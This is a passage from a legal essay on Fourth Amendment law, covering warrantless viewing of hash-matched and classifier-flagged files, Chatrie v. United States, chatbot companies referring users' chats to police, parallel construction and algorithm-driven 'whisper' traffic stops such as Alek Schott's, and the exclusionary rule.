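Digital files raise a problem that was absent in *Jacobsen*, because a company's computer may report a hash match before any employee has seen the user's copy. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL stopped an email because one of its four attachments matched. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, wrote for the Tenth Circuit that NCMEC was a government body or at least a government agent, and that opening the email and the three other attachments went beyond AOL's search. He did not decide whether the analyst could have opened only the matched image.

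Three appeals courts have since said that police may open a matched file without a warrant. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a detective who opened matched files only confirmed what the match had already indicated, and it compared his viewing of the images to the drug test in *Jacobsen*. The Sixth Circuit rejected that comparison in *United States v. Miller* (2020) because viewing an image reveals far more than a yes or no. It relied instead on the virtual certainty that police would see an image a Google employee had already viewed, since the two files had the same hash and the chance that different files share a hash is tiny, by one estimate 1 in 9.2 quintillion. The Eleventh Circuit followed the same reasoning in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026).

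Three other circuits require a warrant. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an officer opened email attachments that nobody at Google or NCMEC had viewed, then described them in detail when he applied for warrants. The court held that he had learned more than Google's computer scan had revealed. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit pointed out that the employee who viewed the original image had opened a stranger's file. Ryan Maher could not have challenged a search of that file, so that search could not take away his privacy in his own. The Fourth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Lowers* (March 2026) and compared a digital file to a sealed manila envelope, which police normally need a warrant to open however strongly they suspect it contains something illegal.

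The judges who require warrants also compare a hash to the labels in *Walter*. In *Brillhart*, Judge Kevin Newsom replied that a computer calculates a hash from the same ones and zeros that produce the picture, so it is not a description somebody attached to the file. He also argued that the limits of a private search depend on which files the company examined, not on how closely it examined them.

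The warrant applications suggest that officers learn something important by looking at the files, even though Newsom is right about the technology. In *Wilson*, *Maher* and *Lowers*, officers used what they had seen to persuade a judge to authorize a wider search. They could not have learned from a hash how old the child appeared to be or what was happening in the picture. Getting a warrant before looking would also have been little burden. The Second Circuit thought that a match might well supply strong probable cause, and the copies that Google sends to police cannot disappear while a detective applies for a warrant. In *Lowers*, more than seven months passed between the upload and a detective first opening the files.

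| Case | What officials opened without a warrant | Did they need one? | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman*, Tenth Circuit, 2016 | An email and four attachments, one of them matched | Yes | Admitted in 2020 because of good faith |
| *Reddick*, Fifth Circuit, 2018 | Matched files in online storage | No | Admitted |
| *Miller*, Sixth Circuit, 2020 | Two matched files | No | Admitted |
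| *Wilson*, Ninth Circuit, 2021 | Four matched attachments | Yes | Federal conviction overturned, though a California court had allowed the evidence |
| *Maher*, Second Circuit, 2024 | One matched file | Yes | Admitted because of good faith |
| *Lowers*, Fourth Circuit, 2026 | At least three matched files | Yes | Admitted because its link to the search was too remote |
| *Brillhart*, Eleventh Circuit, 2026 | One matched file, along with others that employees had viewed | No | Admitted |

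Defendants have won the constitutional argument four times, but only Wilson's federal conviction was overturned. A later section explains why courts so often admit evidence from unlawful searches.

The Second and Fourth Circuits have both rejected a further government argument, that users give up their privacy when they accept terms of service that warn of scanning. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit noted that Google said only that it "may" review content and told users not to assume that it did. The court left open whether a blunter warning could change the result. The Fourth Circuit compared Google's users to hotel guests, who expect housekeeping to enter the room but not the police.

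### From exact matches to guesses

The split concerns files that supposedly match known images exactly, but software can also flag inexact matches. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google's software had flagged videos that could be slightly altered copies of known ones or have innocent footage mixed in. Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of about 220 files that no Google employee had viewed. When a prosecutor told him to seek a warrant, he applied for one without mentioning what he had seen. The magistrate judge found probable cause but refused to sign because he thought Sullivan didn't need a warrant.

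The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and it declined to do so. It still admitted the evidence, partly because the officer had relied on the magistrate's advice. The line between exact and inexact matches is less clear than the court suggested, because the Microsoft software in *Reddick* can also recognize altered copies, and Google told the courts in *Maher* and *Lowers* that its system finds "exact or very similar" images.

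A classifier can flag a file that matches nothing an employee has viewed. The officer then has no earlier viewing to repeat, which removes the main support for the rulings in *Miller* and *Brillhart*. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search must involve a human at some point.

Virtual certainty is also harder to establish with a classifier. If a classifier is right about 95 of every 100 images it flags, police who open them all will see five private pictures unrelated to any crime. That may be accurate enough for probable cause, but it is well short of virtual certainty. Courts would need evidence about the particular program, too. In *Lowers*, the government waived a hearing at which it could have shown how reliable Google's matching was, and the appeals court refused to rely on figures from other cases. A company would find it much harder to produce a convincing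 figure for software that detects new abuse images or threats of violence.

Judge Raymond Randolph, writing separately in *Johnson*, suggested another defense of automated flags. He argued that Google's algorithms resemble drug dogs, since humans train both to detect contraband and neither is human. He would have held that Stephen Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the files because Google had warned him that it checked for such material and would report it.

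The comparison to a drug dog may help to justify the scan, but it offers less support for opening the file. In *United States v. Chadwick* (1977), the Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to open a locked footlocker even though a dog had signaled at it. The comparison also fails for written threats, because a drug dog reacts to a substance that is illegal to possess, while a chat classifier reacts to words and can flag legal writing, such as an angry joke or a violent short story.

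An earlier case, *United States v. Wilbert* (2020), comes close to a ruling on classifiers. A chat service had flagged images with software that analyzed shapes, colors and other features. In an order that does not bind later courts, the Second Circuit held that an officer could view an image an employee had already reviewed but needed a warrant for one the employee had not.

### More human viewing, fewer warrants

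The rule in *Wilbert* is sensible for a single image, but it has an odd overall effect, because the more of a user's private files a company's employees look at, the more of them police may open without a warrant. In *Lowers*, for example, Nico Lowers had uploaded 156 files, and a Google employee had opened 31 of them. The detective could have viewed any of those 31 without a warrant, but she violated the Fourth Amendment by opening at least three of the other 125.

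A company that wants to protect its users' privacy might have software check their pictures so that no employee sees them. In half the courts that have ruled, police then need a warrant. If the company's staff look at everything instead, detectives don't have to get one. Police and prosecutors therefore have a reason to prefer human review, but if they demanded it, the employees might become government agents and the Fourth Amendment would apply to them.

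This result has some merit because an employee who checks a flag can discard an innocent picture before it reaches the police, and most people would rather have a Google employee see a family photo than a detective. But employees also make mistakes. According to *Lowers*, the Ninth Circuit found a violation in a 2024 case where Facebook had reported two images that did not meet the federal definition of abuse material, and an FBI agent had opened them without a warrant. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had flagged a San Francisco father over photos he took of his toddler for a doctor. Google has employees check such flags, but it still reported him, and the police later cleared him.

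Canada avoids this problem because a private search there does not end a person's privacy against the police. American courts could reach much the same result by requiring a warrant whether or not an employee had already looked at the flagged material. The warrant would matter most for the weakest flags. A hash match nearly always establishes probable cause, so the judge's approval is close to a formality. A detective with only a classifier's score would have to explain to the judge what the software is meant to detect and how often it is wrong.

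Police usually do not need a warrant to read the conversations that chatbot companies refer to them, because reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic read flagged conversations before contacting the police. An officer who reads the same messages repeats a private search. If the company also sends a year of older chats that no reviewer has opened, the officer would probably need a warrant to read those, even under Newsom's approach.

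### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

These cases rest on an older argument, known as the third-party doctrine, that people lose their privacy in anything they give to a company. The Supreme Court accepted it in 1976 for a bank's records of a customer's checks and deposits, and in 1979 for the phone numbers a person dials. In both cases, the customer had voluntarily shared the information and taken the risk that the business would pass it on.

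The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) greatly reduced the reach of the third-party doctrine. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police obtained a warrant that required Google to search its location records for phones within 150 meters of the credit union. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detailed data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The records showed a phone's location to within about 20 meters, about every two minutes. The government argued that police had not needed a warrant because Chatrie had chosen to turn the tracking on.

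The Court held, six to three, that police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. Location records reveal far more than checks or dialed numbers, since they can show a person's movements into a home or a doctor's office. People also do not share these records in the ordinary sense, because a phone produces them in the course of normal use. Kagan observed that nearly everything on a smartphone requires opting in to something, so denying protection to whatever a user opted in to would leave very little protected. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid or whether the evidence could be admitted because police had acted in good faith.

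NC Criminal Law predicts that the decision will cover other apps that track their users, such as the Starbucks app, and says it casts serious doubt on applying the third-party doctrine to digital information generally. It is less clear whether the decision covers a tip, because Google handed over Chatrie's data only when police required it.

### Chats that a company volunteers

Most of the premises in Kagan's reasoning fit chatbot conversations well. Chats can be at least as revealing as a map of someone's movements. Kagan compared Google's location records to a personal journal, and the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported said she used AI like a diary. Kagan also lists emails, documents and photographs as things users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them, and a saved chat seems to belong on that list.

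The premise about sharing is more doubtful. People message the chatbot on purpose and expect an answer, so a chat company is more than a storage service. The Supreme Court has long refused to protect someone who confides in a person who turns out to be an informer. However, Google also used location records for its own purposes, including advertising, and the majority did not think this made the records less private. Most courts would probably treat chats much like email.

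The argument fails because nobody demanded the information when Anthropic reported its users. Kagan wrote that officers intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", and Randolph took a similar view in *Johnson*, a month after *Chatrie*. The Supreme Court did say that ordinary phone use does not let companies share private information that can then be "freely passed on to the government". Taken literally, that might cover a voluntary referral. But that reading would undermine *Coolidge*, and the Court would hardly have done that without mentioning it.

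*Chatrie* should matter more after the referral. The Fourth Amendment would still not cover a tip the company volunteered. But if detectives then ask the company for the rest of the user's conversations, they are making a demand that the Fourth Amendment would cover, and the decision strongly supports requiring a warrant.

### Records that a company sells

Buying records from a company falls between demanding them and being given them. The company can refuse to sell, so the government can argue that it has compelled nobody. But a police department that pays for access has decided to obtain the records, unlike one that receives an unsolicited tip. The wording of *Chatrie* supports both sides. The opinion refers to police who "demand" records, but its final statement of the rule is that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" a phone's past locations. "Accesses" is the broader word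 and fits the reasoning better, because Kagan's concern was how much the government could find out about people, and paying for the information does not reduce that.

This argument is strongest for phone locations that data brokers sell, because they are the same kind of record as in *Chatrie*. It is weaker for license plates. Drivers have to display their plates in public, and they cannot consult or delete a camera company's records as Google's users could. Kagan also distinguished an older case about following a car, partly because that surveillance stayed on public roads. But the defendant in *Carpenter* won even though he couldn't edit his phone company's records, and five justices agreed in *United States v. Jones* that long-term GPS tracking of a car invades privacy even in public.

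The outcome for plate records will therefore probably depend on whether many sightings together amount to tracking, which judges in the Flock cases already disagree about. If a court holds that looking up a month of sightings is a search, it should not matter whether the department bought the records or ordered the company to produce them, because otherwise police could avoid the warrant requirement by paying for a subscription.

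Congress could settle the question for data that police buy. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

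## Parallel construction and the concealed start of a case

Parallel construction means giving a criminal case a second origin that police can present in court, so that nobody has to reveal the first. In Anna Hale's case, the first is the flag on her car and the second is the lane change. A defendant who knows only the second cannot ask whether the first was lawful or accurate. American agencies have done this for decades with wiretaps, informants and phone records, and some now do it with software that flags drivers as suspicious based on their routes.

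### How a case gets a second beginning

The practice usually goes like this:

1. An agency learns something from a source it wants to keep secret, such as an intercepted call or a hidden camera.
2. It tells a local officer only enough to find the person, for example a plate number and a highway.
3. The officer looks for a lawful reason to act that does not depend on the source.
4. He uses the encounter to look for evidence, often by asking for consent or calling a drug dog.
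5. His report begins with the reason he found. The prosecutor builds the case on that report, sometimes without knowing about the tip.

Ordinary corroboration also starts with a tip and adds facts that police gather themselves. But in *Illinois v. Gates*, the police showed the judge the anonymous letter along with the travel plans they had confirmed, so the judge could weigh both.

Police may also protect an informant openly. In *McCray v. Illinois* (1967), the Supreme Court let officers withhold an informant's name at a suppression hearing. The officers had acknowledged using an informant and testified about what he told them and how often he had been right before, and the defense had cross-examined them. The judge knew the officers were withholding the name and could have required them to disclose more.

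Parallel construction does not necessarily involve perjury, because an officer's report can omit the tip and still be true in every sentence. He commits perjury if he swears to something he knows is false, for instance that he came across a car on routine patrol when a tip had told him to look for it. If a defense lawyer asks whether anyone told him to look for the car, he has to reveal the tip, refuse to answer or lie, but a lawyer who has never heard of such tips may not think to ask.

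### Why police use traffic stops

Traffic stops are so useful because of *Whren v. United States* (1996). In June 1993, plainclothes officers in an unmarked car saw a Pathfinder wait more than 20 seconds at a stop sign in a part of Washington, DC, known for drug dealing. When they turned back toward it, the driver turned without signaling and drove off fast. The officers stopped the Pathfinder and saw bags of crack cocaine in the hands of the passenger, Michael Whren.

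Whren argued that the traffic violations were a pretext. He said a reasonable officer would not have stopped the car for them, because police rules barred plainclothes officers in unmarked cars from making traffic stops unless a violation threatened someone's immediate safety. The Court unanimously rejected the argument. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "subjective intentions play no role in ordinary, probable-cause Fourth Amendment analysis". If the officer had probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic law, the stop was reasonable. A driver whom police singled out by race could bring a claim under the Equal Protection Clause instead.

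Whren also warned that traffic codes are so detailed that police can catch almost anyone breaking one. Scalia replied that he knew of no principle for deciding when a code had grown too large. Joel Babb, a Texas sheriff's deputy who took tips from federal agents, later testified that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for", as Tau and Burke report. A stop can be lawful even when the officer misreads the code, if the mistake is reasonable. In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), the Court upheld a stop for one broken brake light on that ground, although state law required only one working light.

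*Whren* makes an officer's hidden motive for a stop legally irrelevant, so a judge has little reason to let the defense explore it. Courts could do otherwise, as Washington State's supreme court did in *State v. Ladson* (1999) when it held that the state constitution forbids pretextual stops. Judges there have to ask why the officer really made the stop. In 2012 the court softened the rule to allow a stop with mixed motives if the traffic violation was a genuine and independent reason for it.

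*Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) limits how long a traffic stop can last. A Nebraska officer saw a car drift onto the shoulder for a second or two. He checked the papers of both men inside and gave the driver, Dennys Rodriguez, a written warning. He then asked to walk his police dog around the car, and when Rodriguez refused, the officer made him wait for a second officer. The dog signaled the presence of drugs seven or eight minutes after the warning, and the officers found methamphetamine. The Court held, six to three, that an officer's authority to detain a driver for a traffic violation ends when the officer has finished, or reasonably should have finished, dealing with that violation.

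Police can work within that limit. A dog may sniff a car while another officer is still writing the ticket, as the Court had held in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), so an officer who expects to find drugs can have a dog nearby. He can also ask for consent to search, as Hale's deputy did. But if the dog is late and the driver refuses, the officer needs reasonable suspicion of another crime to justify the delay, and the tip he is supposed to hide may be his best grounds for that suspicion.

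Prosecutors must then either defend the tip or do without it. They did the latter in *United States v. Bowman*, the 2018 appeal over a whisper stop mentioned earlier. The trooper had prolonged the stop because of signs such as nervousness and the food and clothes in the car. The Fourth Circuit found those signs too weak and threw out the conviction, even though the federal tip had been right about the drugs. *Rodriguez* is therefore the most useful check on whisper stops in current law, although it doesn't stop a deputy who has a real violation and a willing driver.

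### Drug agents and phone records

In August 2013, Reuters reporters John Shiffman and Kristina Cooke described how the Special Operations Division, a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), passed tips to police across the country. The DEA had set up the unit in 1994 to fight Latin American drug cartels. About two dozen agencies worked with it, including the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Its tips drew on intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a large database of phone records.

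An internal document told agents to leave the unit out of reports, affidavits, testimony and even conversations with prosecutors, and to use "normal investigative techniques to recreate the information". A former federal agent said he would learn that a certain vehicle would be at a certain truck stop, then ask state police to find an excuse to stop it and bring a dog. DEA officials defended the method as legal, decades old and in almost daily use.

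The secrecy also affected prosecutors. One Florida prosecutor told Reuters that a DEA agent had attributed a tip to an informant, when it had come from an intelligence intercept through the Special Operations Division. The prosecutor lost confidence in the case and never filed charges. A prosecutor cannot disclose what police have kept from him, so a duty of disclosure does little good unless it also binds the police.

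A month later The New York Times revealed Hemisphere, a program in which the government paid AT&T to search its call records for drug investigators. The records went back to 1987 and grew by about four billion calls a day. Investigators often used the program when a suspect threw away a phone. Software looked for a new number whose calls resembled the old one's, which makes Hemisphere an early example of an algorithmic flag.

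Officers' training slides included the instruction to "never refer to Hemisphere in any official document". Once the software had suggested a number, officers could send the phone company an ordinary subpoena for that number's records and cite only those. These records were genuine, but they did not show why police had asked for them. If the software had mistakenly picked the phone of a suspect's cousin, whose calls resembled the suspect's, the defense could not have asked how often it made that mistake. In 2023 Senator Ron Wyden disclosed that the program was still running under the name Data Analytical Services.

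In *Dark Side* (January 2018), Human Rights Watch tried to find out how common such methods were. Its researchers studied 95 relevant criminal cases and government documents, and interviewed defense lawyers and current and former officials. They found enough signs of concealed sources to suspect that federal agencies used them often, but they could not establish a rate, and in many cases could not prove that a concealed source existed. Often the only sign was that an officer had been suspiciously well placed to notice a minor traffic violation.

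That uncertainty arises because the best-concealed cases leave nothing to find. The sample also leans toward defendants whose lawyers were suspicious and fought the case, so it provides little information about the great majority who plead guilty. *Dark Side* is good evidence that the practice existed in several agencies and that courts rarely examined it. The DEA officials' remark that they used it almost daily is better evidence of its frequency than the 95 cases.

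### Travel patterns and group chats

The Border Patrol's program, which Tau and Burke described in November 2025, uses the same method with a different source. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, got authority for a domestic plate-reader program in 2017 and for access to commercial ones in 2020. Cameras photograph each passing plate, and sometimes the driver's face. Software converts the plate image to text and stores it with the location. An algorithm searches these records for what the agency calls an abnormal "pattern of life", such as a route that seems to avoid a checkpoint, and flags the vehicle for an agent to review.

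The agency sets its own criteria. Agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious, but Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. These definitions matter because truck drivers, salespeople and people with relatives near the border all make short trips there for innocent reasons, and the software has no record of why anyone traveled.

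Many of the cameras are hidden inside traffic barrels or other roadside equipment. One, near Phoenix, is more than 120 miles from the Mexican border. CBP said in 2017 that it might use hidden readers for a set period and remove them when an investigation ended, but some have become permanent. A federal grant program, Operation Stonegarden, also pays for local police to buy plate readers, which the Border Patrol can connect to its own system. In 2025, Congress allotted the program $450 million over four years, up from $342 million over the previous four.

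Tips reach local officers informally. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of messages from a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway, in which Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies exchanged tips in June and July 2025. Many of the tips concerned little more than a quick trip to the border region and back. Members also shared drivers' home addresses and social media profiles, and noted which cars were rentals. One member had turned on disappearing messages, which delete themselves.

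A group chat is faster than an official request and leaves fewer records. If a deputy's report omits the tip and the tip is deleted from the chat, the agency may have the only remaining record. Even a prosecutor who wanted to disclose the tip might find nothing to hand over.

The reason for such a stop sometimes becomes public. In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a parcel company driver, for going 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Police and court records show that the Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who usually paid in cash. Prosecutors never charged him and gave up trying to keep the money, but only after the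 company had spent about $20,000 on lawyers. In a California case, a Border Patrol agent told a federal court that he had singled out a Nissan Altima through "targeted analysis on vehicles exhibiting suspicious travel patterns". Agencies can evidently state such facts in writing without ending the program.

The concealment also makes it hard to judge how well the software works. One former agent claimed that 85 percent of his stops found contraband after he learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful stop that rested on plate patterns alone. Settling the question would require matching every flag with what officers found, which is nearly impossible if officers record stops that found nothing as warnings for speeding.

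Private companies now sell ordinary police departments tools that look for patterns in vehicle movements. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, described several from Flock Safety. One alerts police when a suspect vehicle has appeared in several states, another finds vehicles that often travel together, and a third finds vehicles seen at several chosen locations. Flock markets them as a way to uncover criminal networks. It also says its cameras record vehicles at single points in time and do not track people.

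That fairly describes one camera, but listing cars that cross state lines together requires many sightings over time. The tools also differ in how much suspicion police have before they use them. A detective who asks which cars were near three burglaries already has three crimes to investigate. An alert about interstate travel is closer to the Border Patrol's method, unless police already had good reason to suspect the vehicle.

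For a time, the Border Patrol could search at least 1,600 Flock readers in 22 states. A Flock spokesperson told Tau and Burke that the company had paused its pilot programs with federal border and homeland security agencies "for now", and that agencies could search for vehicles wanted in connection with a crime. Nobody appears to have shown that Flock's own pattern tools led to a whisper stop.

### The stop of Alek Schott

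On March 15, 2022, Alek Schott drove his black pickup from the Houston area to Carrizo Springs, Texas, and spent the night at a Holiday Inn about 80 miles from the Mexican border. He worked for his father's company, which supplies equipment for pipelines. In the morning he met a colleague from a partner firm at the hotel, and they drove together to a customer's site to test an engine. Afterwards he dropped her at her car in the hotel parking lot and started home.

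Federal agents knew about the overnight trip, the hotel and the woman. It is unclear whether an algorithm or a person first flagged the truck. A plate reader could have recorded the route, but it could hardly have shown the driver dropping off a passenger at a hotel, so presumably somebody was watching or had access to another camera. According to *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026), the tip reached deputies in Bexar County through the Northwest Highway group. Babb said it came from a man he knew only as "Kiki", who he believed worked at a federal intelligence center in Laredo.

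The Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) reconstructs the stop from video. At 11:12 a.m. Schott passed Babb's parked patrol car south of San Antonio. Babb pulled out, ran the plate twice in about two minutes and stopped Schott. He said the "only reason" for the stop was that Schott had drifted over the fog line, the painted line at the edge of the road. He promised a warning, patted Schott down and had him sit in the patrol car.

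The computer checks came back clean within about three minutes after Babb reached the truck. He kept asking questions, including where Schott had stayed, and explained that he belonged to a criminal interdiction unit and looked for drug and human smuggling. He then asked to search the truck. When Schott said he would "prefer not", Babb called for a drug dog, which arrived nearly 20 minutes later. About 13 minutes passed between the printing of the warning and the dog's arrival, compared with a wait of seven or eight minutes in *Rodriguez*.

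Babb told Schott his grounds were "behavioral analysis". Babb later said Schott had been nervous and vague, according to the Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*. Schott's lawyers reply that the video shows him calm and answering directly. His answers also matched the tip and gave an innocent explanation for most of it. He said he had driven down the night before, named his hotel when Babb asked, and later explained who the colleague was.

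While they waited, Babb told Schott about another driver, who had remarked that Babb was obviously not there to catch speeders. Babb had searched the man's car thoroughly and said the remark would "add into a paragraph if I find something on this guy". Schott's lawyers took this to mean that Babb would have used the remark to justify the search afterwards. If they are right, the written grounds for a search depend partly on whether it finds anything.

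The dog jumped up and barked at the truck. Body-camera video shows that its handler, Martin Molina, gestured upward and said something a split second earlier. Three officers then searched the truck for nearly 40 minutes and found nothing. Babb gave Schott his warning and said that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens". He said this in passing, and nobody has published a count of the unit's searches. Across Texas in 2022, officers searched about one in 19 of the cars they stopped and found contraband in fewer than half of those searches.

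Schott complained and asked for records. In an email on June 29, 2022, he asked for patrol-car video showing grounds for the stop and noted that the county had not answered his records request after months. His lawyers later filed the email as *Exhibit 42* (2025). Babb's car had no forward-facing camera. The sheriff's office told Schott to sue if he was unhappy, according to an account that Charles quotes.

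In June 2023 he sued Babb, Molina, Sheriff Javier Salazar and the county, claiming that the stop, the pat-down, the delay and the search had each violated the Fourth Amendment. He also claimed that a county policy or custom had caused the violations. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a county is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employs a deputy who broke the law.

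The complaint describes the stop as Babb's own decision. The plaintiff's lawyers learned otherwise by questioning Babb under oath and recovering messages from the chat that he had deleted from his phone. One of them, Christie Hebert, told Tau and Burke that they had taken the case as a clear example of an unlawful traffic stop and found "a system of mass surveillance". The lawyers already had hours of video and still did not know how the case had begun, so an ordinary defense lawyer could hardly have guessed it.

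In June 2025 Schott's lawyers asked the court to find the defendants liable without a trial, but the case went to a jury. On September 28, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Bexar County liable. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the jury based its verdict on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. Schott received $76. The title of Fox's blog post for the Cato Institute, *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* (2026), suggests that this was a dollar for each minute.

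Charles overstates the verdict in writing that the jury "struck down" the program. A jury in such a case decides liability and damages, and only a judge can grant the injunction Schott also requested. Neither a ruling on that request nor an appeal appears to be public yet.

The verdict is a serious warning to departments that run whisper stops, because the jury blamed the county as well as the deputy. But Schott won largely because his own dashboard camera showed him staying in his lane. Without the video, the jury would have had to choose between his word and Babb's. If he had touched the line, *Whren* would have justified the stop whatever Kiki had said, and his case would have depended on the delay and the dog. Hale's lane change was real and she consented, so the verdict would help her very little.

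### The case for secrecy

Agencies argue first that disclosure would teach criminals how to avoid detection. CBP's lawyers told Texas officials that releasing records "would permit private citizens to anticipate weaknesses in a police department" and could endanger officers. According to former officials, the Border Patrol has proposed dropping charges rather than reveal where its license plate readers are and how it uses them. A smuggler who knew which roads had cameras, or how many trips trigger a flag, could avoid detection. When the source is a human informant, disclosure can also get someone killed.

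This is a good reason to keep a camera's location or a numerical threshold secret, but not to hide the fact that a tip existed, since smugglers can already read about the program in the news. Police also defend plate readers openly in court. In October 2026, for example, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network of more than 500 devices and to warrantless searches of its data, according to Menconi's *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (2026).

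The second argument is that the lawful basis for the stop is enough by itself. Nobody has a right to change lanes without signaling, and the cocaine was in Hale's trunk whether or not an analyst sent a text. If the officer could lawfully have stopped her without a tip, it is hard to say what she lost because he had one. *Whren* supports this argument, and so, to a point, does the rule admitting evidence from an independent source, which the next section covers.

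The weakness of the lawful-basis argument is that it assumes the second basis is true and separate from the first. A deputy asked to find a reason to stop a particular car has a motive to see one. That motive bears on whether a judge should believe him, even if it does not affect whether a real violation justifies a stop. Judges who do not know about the tip will take him for an ordinary traffic officer. Secrecy also hides anything illegal in the first step, such as a plate search that a judge like Sara Hill would find unconstitutional. The argument is therefore strongest when the officer has video of the violation and the court knows about the tip.

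### Germany's staged traffic checks

German police use a similar method, which lawyers there call a *legendierte Kontrolle*, a check with a cover story. In 2015, Frankfurt detectives investigating a drug ring learned through covert surveillance that one member was driving cocaine in from the Netherlands. To avoid alerting a more important suspect, who was in Morocco, they asked traffic police to stop the driver for an ordinary violation. Officers stopped him for speeding, searched the car without a judge's order and found about eight kilograms of cocaine.

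The Federal Court of Justice upheld his conviction in April 2017 (2 StR 247/16). It held that police may act to prevent danger and investigate a crime at the same time, and that the state police law permitted the search even though a criminal investigation was under way. The trial court could use the cocaine as evidence because the suspected offense was serious enough that a judge could have ordered a search under the code of criminal procedure.

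The court also required a true and complete file. Police may hide the real reason for the stop from the driver at the roadside, but prosecutors, the courts and the defense must be able to learn it. The judge who first ordered the driver's detention had not known about the Frankfurt investigation. The trial was still fair because prosecutors had added the background to the file before bringing charges.

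German critics object that the ruling lets detectives use traffic police powers to avoid asking a judge for a search order. The objection is strong, especially because the Frankfurt detectives apparently had enough evidence to ask. The case also offers little guidance on weak flags, because the police knew a good deal about this driver and his cargo, while the analyst who texted Hale's deputy knew only that her route looked odd.

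On disclosure, though, the German rule addresses most of the American arguments for secrecy. It lets police keep a cover story for as long as an investigation needs one, but they must disclose the truth before the defendant has to answer the charge. A file can record that a federal analyst reported a suspicious travel pattern without revealing where any camera is, and a judge could examine the rest in private. That would address an American agency's possible objection that its need for secrecy never ends because it uses the same cameras every day. Under such a rule, the file on Hale would begin with the analyst's text message, and her lawyer could ask what had prompted it.

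## Why the exclusionary rule rarely reaches a tip

Even if Anna Hale's lawyer learned about the analyst's text message, a judge would probably still admit the cocaine. The exclusionary rule keeps evidence out of a criminal trial when police obtained it through an unconstitutional search or seizure, and sending a tip is neither. The lawyer would have to find a constitutional violation in how the agency got its information, and then connect that violation to the search of Hale's trunk.

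### How the rule reaches later evidence

The Fourth Amendment does not say what should happen to evidence that police obtain unlawfully. The Supreme Court began excluding it from federal trials in *Weeks v. United States* (1914) and required state courts to do the same in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). The rule's main purpose today is to deter unlawful searches, since officers have less reason to conduct them if prosecutors cannot use what they find. The Court does not regard exclusion as a right of the accused, so it applies the rule only where it expects the deterrent benefit to outweigh the loss of reliable evidence.

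The rule also covers evidence that police find by following up on an unlawful search. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers raided a company's office without authority and took its papers. A judge ordered them to give the papers back, but the government had copied some of them and used what it learned to subpoena the originals. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that evidence acquired in this way "shall not be used at all". He added that the government could still prove the same facts if it learned them from an independent source.

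In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), federal agents without probable cause broke into James Wah Toy's home behind his San Francisco laundry. Toy told them that a man named Johnny had heroin. The agents found Johnny Yee, who handed some over. Toy's statement worked much like a tip, because it sent the agents to another address. The Court held that prosecutors could not use Yee's heroin against Toy, because the agents had found it by exploiting the unlawful entry. They could use it against Toy's co-defendant, Wong Sun, because the agents had not invaded Wong Sun's own privacy by taking the drugs from Yee.

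### Five conditions

To have evidence excluded, the accused needs all of the following:

1. Police, or somebody acting for them, carried out an unlawful search or seizure.
2. It violated the accused's own rights.
3. It led to the evidence.
4. No exception applies.
5. The accused knows enough about it to file a motion.

Changing one fact in Hale's case makes it a better test of these conditions. Suppose that instead of using roadside cameras, the analyst demanded a month of location records for Hale's phone from an app company, without a warrant, and software found the three trips in them. Everything else stays the same, from the text message to the cocaine. After *Chatrie*, demanding the records was a search, and without a warrant it was almost certainly unlawful.

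| Condition | Chatbot company's referral | Travel-pattern flag from cameras | Unlawful pull of phone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful search or seizure | Usually absent, because a private company searched | Disputed | Present |
| Accused's own rights | Present for the user's own chats | Disputed | Present for her own phone |
| Link to the evidence | Usually clear | Clear if the deputy was looking for the car | Clear, but prosecutors may call it too weak |
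| No exception | Seldom matters | Good faith is likely to apply | Depends on the facts below |
| Knowledge | Usual, because the messages are often the evidence | Rare | Rare |

Most company referrals fail the first condition. A travel-pattern flag might meet it before a judge like Sara Hill, but the driver will rarely hear about the flag. Melisa Kyle won her suppression motion in Hill's court. It helped that the deputy who stopped her had also looked up her plate himself, because her lawyers could identify the search and the person who made it.

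An inaccurate flag does not meet the first condition either. If software is wrong 99 times out of 100, its output cannot justify a stop, but police violate nobody's rights just by receiving it.

### Whose rights the search violated

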